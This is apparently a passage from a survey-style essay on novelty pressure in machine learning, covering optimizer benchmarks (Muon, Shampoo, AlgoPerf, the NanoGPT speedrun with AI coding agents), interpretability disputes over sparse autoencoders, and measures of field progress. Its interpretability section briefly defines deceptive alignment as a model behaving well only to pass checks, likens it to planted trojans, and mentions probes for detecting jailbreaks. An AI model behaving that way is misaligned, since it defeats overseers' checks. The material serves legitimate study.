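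A small example shows how the two kinds of update differ. Suppose *G* has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its singular values are 9, in the direction (1, 1), and 1, in the direction (1, −1). Adam without averages replaces every entry with its sign, which gives the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), so the update does nothing in the direction (1, −1). UVᵀ has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and acts equally in both directions.

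### Whether Muon is a renaming

Computing a singular value decomposition at every step would be slow. Muon instead scales the averaged gradient down to a matrix *X*, replaces it with

aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

and repeats this five times, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Each round turns a singular value *s* into as + bs³ + cs⁵ and leaves *U* and *V* alone. In the example, the singular values start at 0.99 and 0.11 after scaling and end at about 0.70 and 0.75. They are not exactly 1, but they are now nearly equal. The procedure needs only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly, and Muon doesn't have to store Shampoo's two running totals.

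The equivalence proof covers a single step without momentum. In practice, Shampoo accumulates its two matrices over many steps, while Muon averages the gradients first and then evens out the directions, so their updates differ. Muon also updates only the hidden layers' matrices, and AdamW updates the remaining parameters.

Muon's inventors were open about its origins. Two of them, Bernstein and Newhouse, had published the link between Shampoo and UVᵀ in September 2024, and the Muon repository has a section on the connection to Shampoo. Muon is best described as a new and practical version of a known idea.

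The repository's own claim was also fairly modest, at more than 30 per cent extra "sample efficiency", close to what Wen and colleagues later measured in small models. The claim of a twofold gain was repeated long after their benchmark, for instance in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which calls it "not a marginal improvement".

Muon's success has led to many variants. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) lists ten recent ones, including Muon+, Muon++, AdaMuon, NorMuon and Newton-Muon. The name "Muon" can also refer to different algorithms, so two papers can report different results for it without either being wrong. Semenov and colleagues found that the basic version did worse than AdamW with small batches, while a version with weight decay on all parameters did much better. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used programming library, describes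 three ways of scaling Muon's updates.

### Muon in larger models

The largest models in Wen and colleagues' benchmark had 1.2 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 have since adopted Muon or a variant for pretraining, and NVIDIA also cites Kimi K2 and GLM-5 as examples. Adoption by teams that pay for their own computing is good evidence that a method works at that scale, but it doesn't show how much faster the method is, because developers rarely train the same large model twice to compare optimizers.

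Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA did make such comparisons. They trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on one to three trillion tokens, and report that Muon and SOAP consistently reached a lower loss than AdamW. They transferred learning rates between optimizers by matching the average size of the updates. This takes less compute than a full learning-rate search for each optimizer, but it assumes that updates of the same average size work equally well for all of them.

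The downstream results were more mixed than the losses. In a 30-billion-parameter model trained with equal batch sizes, Muon averaged 82.5 per cent on mathematics and AdamW 79.7, but both scored 62.2 on coding. In the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon led by 4.5 points on coding and trailed by 3.3 on mathematics, but it also used batches twice as large as AdamW's. Khona and colleagues' stronger finding is that Muon and SOAP kept working well with very large batches, while AdamW became unstable. Large batches let developers spread the work over more machines, so this advantage could matter more than the tokens saved.

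A sequel to the 2025 benchmark offers an explanation for Muon's shrinking lead. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, argue that part of the problem lies in weight decay. Many layers of a modern Transformer normalize their outputs, so only the direction of a weight matrix matters and not its overall size. An update of a given length turns a large matrix less than a small one. Weight decay controls this turning only indirectly, by limiting the matrix's size. Their method, Hyperball, fixes both sizes:

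W_new = R · N(W − ηR · N(u))

Here *u* is the update from Adam or Muon, *R* is the starting size of the weight matrix, and *N* scales a matrix to size 1. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's gain over AdamW was about 10 per cent with ordinary weight decay and 20 to 30 per cent with Hyperball. With Hyperball, the best learning rate also changed less with the model's width and depth, which would reduce the amount of tuning needed.

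In a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. The earlier curves had predicted that Muon would finish with a slightly higher loss than AdamW in a case close to this one. But Wen and colleagues chose the settings for both runs by hand, without the search that had made their first study convincing, and they were now testing their own method. The result suggests that the gain can persist in larger models, but doesn't measure it precisely.

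### The AlgoPerf competition

Each benchmark above had its own rules, so supporters of a losing method can call them unfair. A standing competition could settle some of these arguments by fixing the rules before anyone enters. George Dahl and colleagues proposed one, AlgoPerf, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023). They thought progress on training algorithms had stalled because the field had no convincing way to compare them.

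*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition, which drew 18 entries from ten teams. Each entry had to train eight different networks for tasks such as recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text. The organisers fixed the hardware, the models and a target score for each task, then measured how long each entry took to reach each target. Entrants could change the update rule, the batch size and how training examples were chosen.

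The competition had two sets of rules for tuning. Under the first, entrants named in advance one range of settings to use for every task. The organisers tried five settings from that range and scored only the fastest. They repeated this five times with different random seeds and took the median, so that one lucky run could not decide the result. Under the second, entries had to run without any tuning by the user, and time they spent adjusting their own settings counted as training time.

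A version of Shampoo won under the first set of rules, training about 28 per cent faster on average than the organisers' tuned baseline, NAdamW. The time included Shampoo's extra computation, so the result supports matrix-based methods more strongly than a reduction in training tokens would. Under the second set, Schedule-Free AdamW won and was the only entry to beat the baseline, by about 8 per cent.

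The averages can overstate the speed of algorithms that fail, because Kasimbeg and colleagues counted an algorithm that missed a target as having reached it just as time ran out. No entry reached every target. By this measure, Shampoo was only 2 per cent faster than the entry in second place. It was the fastest on two of the eight tasks and won mainly because it trained reliably on most of them.

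Comparing optimizers this fairly takes a lot of computing time and engineering work. Scoring the entries took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight GPUs each, or more than five years on one such machine. The organisers also had to make two programming frameworks equally fast, and found that speed differences of up to 60 per cent between them could come from the code alone. To reduce the computing time, they suggest dropping the modified tasks used to catch overfitting and cutting the number of repeats from five to three.

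### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan started, is a cheaper public contest built on a single small model. Participants train a language model with 124 million parameters until its loss on a fixed set of text reaches 3.28. By May 2025, 21 successive records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 3.

Most of the improvements are too small to support a conventional paper. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes behind a later series of records and estimates that none saved more than four seconds. The changes were worthwhile together, and each is available in the shared code. Anyone who proposes a new trick has to beat a record that already includes the earlier ones, which makes it hard to compare against a weak baseline.

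However, participants could change the architecture, code and optimizer together, so a record time did not isolate the optimizer's effect. In 2026 Jordan added a track that isolates it. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the rules. The model and data stay fixed, and participants may change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the starting weights and learning-rate schedule. They try to reach the target loss in as few steps as possible. Results must pass a statistical test against the noise floor, which stops people from winning with a lucky seed.

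Supporters of any method can improve its baseline and publish the settings. According to the *Leaderboard* of a project that works on the track, Muon's starting entries in April 2026 needed 3,600 and 3,500 steps and differed only in learning rate and weight decay. By June, a tuned version with weight decay needed 3,325 steps.

AdamW seems to have received less attention; a public contest lets people tune an old method but doesn't ensure that anyone will. The sequel by Wen and colleagues reports an AdamW baseline of 5,625 steps from a single run, 1.7 times as many as tuned Muon. In their carefully tuned 2025 benchmark, the speedup was at most 1.4 times. The model and data differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but more tuning would probably help AdamW. Adding Hyperball to Adam lowered the count to 4,875, whereas adding it to Muon did not reduce it below 3,325.

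Another repository, *modded nanogpt remixed*, has separate baselines for Adam and Muon. Its maintainer admits that the two also differ in parts of the architecture and invites others to remove the differences. This is a clearer warning than most tables of results include.

### AI agents on the step-counting track

Prime Intellect, an AI company, let two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, work on the track for about two weeks in spring 2026. The agents made about 10,000 runs. Claude Code reached 2,930 steps, mainly by tuning settings and combining published methods. The human record at the time was 2,990.

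In one phase, the company required every idea to pass a novelty check before an agent could test it, and neither agent improved on the baseline. This is a rare direct test of a novelty requirement. But the successful phases also depended on new ideas, because the agents took much of their material from methods that people had just posted. Stronger models have since replaced the ones in the trial, so the failure is weak evidence about what AI agents can invent now.

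Like many human researchers, the agents also sometimes tried a new optimizer without first tuning its learning rate, and they dropped some promising methods too early. Prime Intellect cites Shampoo and SOAP in the first phase as an example, and the later record used SOAP for some of the model's weights. Claude Code also got about 20 steps closer to the target by removing parts one at a time and retuning the rest, because some of the parts had been making results worse.

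### Tokens, seconds and tuning effort

Even a perfectly run contest can leave open which optimizer a developer should use. The step-counting track, for example, doesn't limit how long a step takes. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on two small language models and two small image classifiers. They tried 23 combinations of settings for each optimizer on each task, then trained the best one with five seeds. Given the same amount of data, Muon had a lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs.

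Given the same training time, Muon kept its lead on images, but AdamW did better on language, by 3 to 7 per cent in average loss over the run. Muon's optimizer steps took 56 to 70 per cent of the training time, compared with 6 to 9 per cent for AdamW. The overhead advertised in the Muon repository is below 3 per cent. Both figures can be right, because the work of evening out a matrix doesn't grow with the amount of text in a batch, so it takes a smaller share of the time when batches are larger. The language models in this comparison processed only 4,096 tokens per step, while Khona and colleagues used at least 25 million in their main experiments. Akhtar and colleagues also used a basic version of the code on a single GPU, and say that their timings don't apply to larger models or faster code.

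The amount of tuning mattered too. With one combination picked at random from the 23, Muon's loss was on average 13.7 per cent worse than with its best combination, and AdamW's was 7.5 per cent worse. With the best of ten random combinations, both figures fell below 1 per cent. A developer who can do only one large run may prefer AdamW, even if Muon would reach a lower loss after a long search. But Wen and colleagues had found that only Muon's learning rate needed retuning as models grew, so developers who can search on small models first may prefer Muon.

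Contests also rank particular implementations rather than the ideas behind them, a limitation Kasimbeg and colleagues call inescapable. A losing method might win with faster code or a better range of settings, and a method that wins on a model with 124 million parameters might offer nothing at 70 billion. They recommend that anyone who publishes an optimizer also publish the range of settings to search and a procedure for searching it within a given budget. Later researchers could then run the method as its inventors intended when they use it as a baseline, instead of guessing at the settings.

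## Interpretability research: disputed reinvention and simple baselines

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, and many hope to use the results to check whether AI systems are safe. In 2023 one of them accused his colleagues of renaming older ideas. Two years later, several groups found that the field's most popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, often did worse than simpler methods. These complaints are separate, and it takes different evidence to show whether an idea is old, whether its users credited earlier work, and whether it works better than existing methods.

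### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a vector of numbers called activations. Researchers search these vectors for *features*, properties of the text that the model represents, such as being in Arabic. A single entry in the vector, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated properties. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, this happens because the network stores more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction rather than its own neuron.

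For example, two neurons can hold three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activations are (2, 0). Taking the dot product of this vector with each direction gives 2, −1 and −1, and setting negative results to zero leaves only the first feature. But if all three are equally active, they cancel out and the activations are (0, 0). Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once, a condition called sparsity.

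A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the features from recorded activations. For an activation vector *x*, it computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m + c

Each *z* is the strength of one candidate feature, called a latent, and each *d* is its direction. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of *x*. The second penalizes the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, may have 73,728 latents for activations of 2,304 numbers. A language model usually labels each latent after reading texts that activate it. Researchers steer the original model toward a concept by raising the strength of one latent while it generates text.

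### Casper's list of renamed ideas

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made the accusation of renaming in *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence* (2023), a series of 12 posts. He described interpretability researchers in AI safety as a small community held together by personal ties, in which people often advised newcomers to start projects instead of reading the literature. He gave several pairs of terms:

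| Term in the safety community | Earlier or more common term | Casper's reason for pairing them |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemanticity and superposition | Entanglement, distributed coding | Both concern neurons that mix several concepts |
| Reverse-engineering "circuits" | Program synthesis and translation between programming languages | Both require writing a program that explains observed behaviour |
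| Contrast-consistent search | Contrastive probing | Both train a classifier on pairs of contrasting statements |
| Deceptive alignment (behaving well only to pass checks) | Trojans (bad behaviour that an attacker plants behind a secret cue) | Detecting and fixing them is almost the same technical problem |

Casper did not prove that the pairs are equivalent, and some are closer to analogies. One reader replied that calling work on circuits a reinvention of program synthesis was far too strong. Another objected that deception depends on how we judge a model's reasoning and, unlike a trojan, need not produce wildly different behaviour. Casper had helped to develop a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools can find trojans, and he discussed it in an interview with Filan (2023).

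The evidence of reinvention is strongest for the first pair, entanglement and superposition. Researchers had studied entanglement under that name since at least 2012, and in 2016 Arora and colleagues had already used "superposition" to describe vectors for words with several meanings. But entanglement is a broader idea, since it includes cases where two concepts are mixed across two neurons and a change of axes can separate them. In superposition there are more concepts than neurons, such as three concepts in two neurons, so no change of axes can give each concept its own neuron. Superposition is therefore one cause of entanglement, although according to Casper a 1989 study of distributed coding had already dealt with representations that hold more concepts than they have dimensions.

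Casper objected that two influential articles by Chris Olah and colleagues, from 2017 and 2020, barely discussed the work on entanglement. He acknowledged that the researchers seemed to know about it and that a 2022 paper discussed it much more thoroughly. This looks more like slow and incomplete crediting than an attempt to hide a source.

### What sparse dictionary learning already provided

The origin of SAEs is easier to check because the older method has a formula. Sparse dictionary learning looks for a set of directions *D*, the dictionary, and a sparse list of strengths *f* for each vector *h* that minimize

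‖h − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where the last term counts the strengths that are not zero. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) states this problem and presents SAEs as a way to solve it. The SAE's directions are the columns of *D*. Its training formula adds up the strengths instead of counting them, because a count gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

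The SAE also computes all the strengths in one step, while traditional sparse coding runs a separate optimization for each input. The single step saves a great deal of computation, but Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that it can give less accurate strengths.

These shortcuts were not new either. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) traces the version above to 2011 and TopK, which keeps only the *K* largest strengths, to 2014. Researchers had also used dictionary learning to study language representations before, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites examples from 2018 and 2021.

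The SAE papers of 2023 and the work that followed made real contributions to the use of an old method. The 2023 papers added evidence that many latents in language models had recognisable meanings. Over the next year, researchers scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of trained SAEs.

The earlier work was also credited at first. One of the two papers that started the wave, by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, has "dictionary learning" in its title. Later papers left out some of the history, which can make an old technique look new even if nobody renames it. The chess study credits the two 2023 papers with introducing SAEs, and a timeline by Kantamneni and colleagues lists TopK under a paper from June 2024. The timeline covers only SAEs for language models, but a newcomer could easily mistake it for the full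 history.

### "Mechanistic" as the name of a community

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which also became the name of a group of researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the label:

1. Research that finds the causal steps by which a network turns its input into its output.
2. Any research on a network's internals.
3. Any research by people from the mechanistic interpretability community.
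4. Any interpretability research at all.

Chris Olah first used the term "mechanistic interpretability" publicly in 2020, for work on image classifiers. The usual approach to explaining those models was to highlight the pixels that most influenced a decision, so the new name marked a real difference in method. Researchers who adopted the name then turned to language models, where others were already studying neurons, attention and internal representations, and had held their own workshop since 2018. Some of these earlier researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing their tools.

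Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. A popular guide to the field credited it to a 2022 paper, but two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. The earlier work Saphra and Wiegreffe list includes their own, so they are not neutral, but readers can check the dates.

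Reviewers' taste for novelty can't explain much of this isolation, because until mid-2023 the community shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute it to separate social circles and publishing habits. They think incentives mattered mainly afterwards, when established researchers began to call the work they had already been doing "mechanistic" because grants and students were going to work with that label. They also credit the newer community with making interpretability popular.

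### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well SAEs can detect a concept in a text and steer a model to write about it. They used the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each, and took 500 concepts per layer from the published labels for Gemma Scope. For each concept they generated 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept.

One of the simplest methods was difference-in-means. It averages the activations for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it:

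w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Multiplying a new activation vector by *w* gives a detection score, and adding a multiple of *w* to the activations steers the model.

The detection column below gives the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

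| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (finetuning that edits activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (smaller model, 20 concepts per layer) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (finetuning with a few added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' new method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
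| SAE, latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Most of the SAEs' deficit in detection came from the labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the SAEs' results. Counting words did nearly as well, which suggests the generated texts made detection fairly easy.

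Better selection did not help with steering, where prompting was far ahead. Prompting is a demanding baseline because developers train chat models to follow prompts, but it is also the obvious first thing to try. Even this paper, with a subtitle about simple baselines outperforming SAEs, introduces a new named method, ReFT-r1. It beat difference-in-means and SAEs at steering in its inventors' own test.

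### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on *probing*, which means training a simple classifier to read a property from a model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a named athlete plays basketball. They expected SAEs to help most when training data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the test data.

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher who picks the best of several methods on validation data, then checked whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to the choices improved the test score. With plenty of data, the simulated researcher picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes did not help on average with scarce or unbalanced data either. For mislabelled and shifted data, where validation scores would be misleading, they compared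 an SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage. One SAE latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (a score of 0.99) but scored only 0.64 on French texts.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, the SAE probe outperformed the baseline on 2.2 per cent of datasets. This rose to 19.6 per cent when the SAE probe could use the whole text, then fell to 8.7 per cent when the baseline could too, through a small attention mechanism. Much of the apparent advantage had come from giving only the SAE probe access to the whole text.

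A post about the study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, says that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline, and that they had "really wanted SAEs to win".

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose team had built Gemma Scope, published disappointing results of their own. They trained probes to recognize harmful requests and tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on this test. Probes using about 20 SAE latents did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new data, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

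Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. Linear probes trained on its reconstruction of the activations also did worse on the new data than probes trained on the activations themselves. But the team could not tell whether better SAEs would fix this or whether "harmful intent" is too complicated to break down into a few latents.

DeepMind's interpretability team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority, while keeping SAEs as one tool among others. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reported this as a retreat from mechanistic interpretability in general, but the team planned to continue other interpretability work. DeepMind has since published a technical paper on Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, which is cited in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

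The three negative studies are not fully independent. All relied mainly on Gemma models and Gemma Scope, and two researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, worked on both the probing study and the DeepMind study. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core tests on a Llama model with SAEs from another group.

### Searching for unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that they concern the wrong kind of task. In probing and steering, the researcher names the concept in advance, and there are many good ways to act on a known concept. They consider SAEs more useful for discovering unknown concepts, such as what makes people click on a headline.

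One group addressed that question by training an SAE on headlines, picking the latents that best predicted clicks and having a language model label them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting, and human raters found them more helpful. Rajiv Movva led that study and also co-wrote the essay by Peng and colleagues, so the essay's endorsement is not independent. The essay's other main example comes from Anthropic, where researchers found a "rabbit" latent active before a model began the line of verse that ended in that word. Further interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. Peng and colleagues report no comparison with a simpler method in that case.

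Imperfect latents do less harm in this kind of search because researchers can check a suggested concept directly against the data. The DeepMind team similarly learned from an SAE latent for question marks that only the harmless prompts in their training data contained questions. They removed such clues before training any probes, which also helped the linear probe that later beat the SAEs.

Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find a similar flaw in a dataset for recognizing AI-written text, where the AI texts ended in a full stop more often than the human texts. They could also detect the flaw by running an ordinary classifier over a large collection of text. This weakens the case for SAEs as a discovery tool only slightly, because they ran the classifier after they had already found the flaw with an SAE.

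### Rebuttals and random controls in 2026

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They relabelled latents using the tags people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. With these labels, SAEs steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting.

The result supports the view that bad labels had lowered SAEs' scores. But Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original paper, which tested it on different concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, perhaps because the labels were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. A fair comparison would require rerunning LoRA on the same concepts.

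Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and found that disagreements often depended on the baseline. In one benchmark on making a model answer in a chosen language, difference-in-means scored 84.5 when applied to the model's activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE latents. This gap cannot be attributed to the SAE alone, because the two versions used different layers.

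Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, questioned the usual measures of SAE quality. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

They then trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). One version was only partly random, because its directions could move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6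 with a meaningful feature at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. High scores are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features, but the experiment does not show that SAEs learn nothing.

Older work on probing had already used random controls of this kind. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite studies from 2018 and 2019 in which badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Researchers who knew that work had a reason to run the same check on SAEs from the start.

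## Whether novelty pressure slows progress in the field as a whole

Some critics of novelty pressure argue that it slows machine learning as a whole. Their argument has four steps:

1. Reviewers and employers reward new, named methods more than tests of old ones.
2. Researchers therefore put less effort into testing and tuning.
3. Without tuned baselines, nobody can tell which gains are real, so later work doesn't build on them.
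4. The field therefore advances more slowly than it would under a different reward.

The evidence for the first step is indirect but reasonable. The Netflix Prize supports the second, and recommender research, where tuned older methods beat many newer ones, supports the third. The fourth is much harder to establish because it compares the field with a hypothetical one, and machine learning could be advancing very fast but still more slowly than it might have.

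### Published gains and actual gains

Weak baselines make a field appear to progress faster than it does. In the first example, the old method scored 70 untuned and 73 tuned. If five groups each published a new method over five years that scored 73, and compared it with the untuned version, the literature would contain five gains of 3 points, or 15 points in all, but nobody would have beaten the tuned old method. If the first group had published the tuned settings instead, the other four would have had to score above 73 to claim an advance.

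Adding up published gains therefore can't show whether a field is improving. A better check is to follow the absolute scores on one unchanged test over many years.

### A decade of text retrieval

Timothy Armstrong and three colleagues at the University of Melbourne did this for text retrieval, the study of search programs. In *ad hoc* retrieval, a program ranks a fixed collection of documents in response to a query. Since the 1990s, a series of public evaluations called TREC had supplied collections, queries and relevance judgements, so results from different years were comparable. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) analysed a decade of published results on these collections. The group's workshop paper from the same year, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, covers 108 papers from two leading conferences, SIGIR (1998–2008) and CIKM (2004–2008).

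The usual score was mean average precision. For each document relevant to a query, one calculates the fraction of documents ranked at or above it that are relevant. The average of these fractions is the query's average precision. If a query has two relevant documents and the program ranks them first and fourth, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. The program's score is the mean over all queries.

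Many papers reported a significant improvement, yet the scores showed no upward trend. Only three of the papers contained an ad hoc result better than the best automatic entry in the original TREC evaluation. Many of the results reported as improvements in 2008 were below the median entry of ten years earlier. Terrier, a free search program released in 2005, scored 0.248 on the 1998 collection, higher than all but four of the results published on that collection since Terrier's release. A paper's final score depended more on the quality of its baseline than on its publication date.

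The best of many TREC entries was probably helped by luck, which makes it hard to beat. But later researchers had an advantage, because the collections and judgements were already public. Armstrong and colleagues also found that scores rose on one task, a 2003 web task called topic distillation, so their method could detect progress.

In a separate study, *Has adhoc retrieval improved since 1994?*, Armstrong and colleagues looked at the TREC entries themselves. Each year's collection differs in difficulty, so they ran five public search programs, in 17 configurations, on nine collections from 1994 to 2005 and used the results to compare entries from different years. Neither the median nor the best entries had improved.

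These studies are strong evidence that the published gains did not accumulate, but weaker evidence about why. Ranking by text alone may have been close to its limit by the mid-1990s, in which case better incentives would not have raised the scores much. That limit would explain the flat trend, but not why so many papers reported gains over baselines that a free program could beat.

The complaint was still current nine years later. Lin (2018) contrasted retrieval with natural-language processing, where papers copy the best earlier results into their tables and so maintain an informal leaderboard. He thought natural-language processing reviewers would probably reject the hand-picked comparisons common in retrieval. Both fields want new methods, but if he was right, weak baselines are easier to notice in natural-language processing, so the effect of novelty pressure depends on more than its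 strength.

### Metric learning

Metric learning trains a network to turn images into vectors so that pictures of the same thing, such as one species of bird, end up close together. Researchers in this field mostly propose new loss functions, the formulas that training minimizes. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that many papers had changed other things along with the loss, including the network, the vector length, the optimizer and how training images were altered. It also found that some accuracy measures were misleading and that researchers trained without a validation set, which let them use test scores to guide their choices.

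Once these problems were fixed, the newest losses did only slightly better than the classic ones, and sometimes no better, although papers had reported dramatic gains in accuracy. Musgrave and colleagues add that many papers include a theory of why the new loss works. If the gain doesn't exist, the theory must be wrong too, so a reader who learns it without hearing about the failed comparison is worse off than one who read neither.

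*Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (2019), an independent comparison, also found that recent methods performed very differently under identical settings. This result is less clear because identical settings can put a new method at a disadvantage, as in the Transformer studies. Researchers also tend to re-examine fields where they already suspect a problem, so retrieval, recommenders and metric learning may be worse than average.

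### Large fields and their leading papers

In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from all of science. When a field published more papers in a year, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already famous, and the list of most-cited papers changed less. According to Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021), they argue that researchers who face too many papers compare each one with existing paradigms instead of judging it on its merits, which makes it harder for new ideas to get noticed.

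Chu and Evans's claim that new ideas get too little attention can be true even if novelty pressure rewards them too much. Rewarding new names increases the number of papers that claim a new method, and a reader who sees 50 such claims a week has less time to find the one that matters. However, Chu and Evans did not measure renaming or weak baselines, so their data can't show that this happens.

Chu and Evans also say they cannot rule out the passage of time as an explanation. A young field may try many directions until it settles on a good one, which then attracts more researchers. In that case, the stable list of leading papers would cause the field's growth rather than result from it.

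Citations measure attention, which is a poor guide to progress in a field that builds tools. Researchers have cited the Adam optimizer for over a decade because it works and people still use it. If the list of most-cited papers never changed, a reader could not tell from the citations whether researchers had overlooked better optimizers or nobody had found one.

Machine learning may also be an exception. In a blog post about the study, the physicist Steve Hsu (2021) found the hypothesis plausible but argued that new tools, such as deep learning, can still spread fast if a single laboratory can check that they work. This seems right for large effects, but it applies less well to a gain of half a percentage point, which a small laboratory can't easily distinguish from noise.

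### How fast AI has improved

The strongest evidence against stagnation is how fast AI has improved. Researchers often measure this by algorithmic efficiency, or how much the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using data on some 230 models, that it had fallen by about a factor of three a year, which compounds to a factor of about 22,000 from 2012 to 2023.

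Newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the problem that benchmarks wear out within months or years, so old and new models rarely take the same tests. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α describes how sharply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. With α = 2, a model one unit more capable scores 88 per cent. Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks put every model on one scale, including pairs that had no benchmark in common. Combining capability with estimates of training compute then gave an efficiency gain of about sixfold a year.

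Anson Ho, who led both studies, acknowledges the uncertainty in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written for the research group Epoch AI. The intervals around the sixfold figure run from 2 to 50, depending on the family of models, and two other ways of analysing the same data gave 10 and 20. Simple trend lines can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which would imply a gain of 5¹², or 244 million, per year. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the figure between 16 and 60 for models that catch up with an earlier level of ability.

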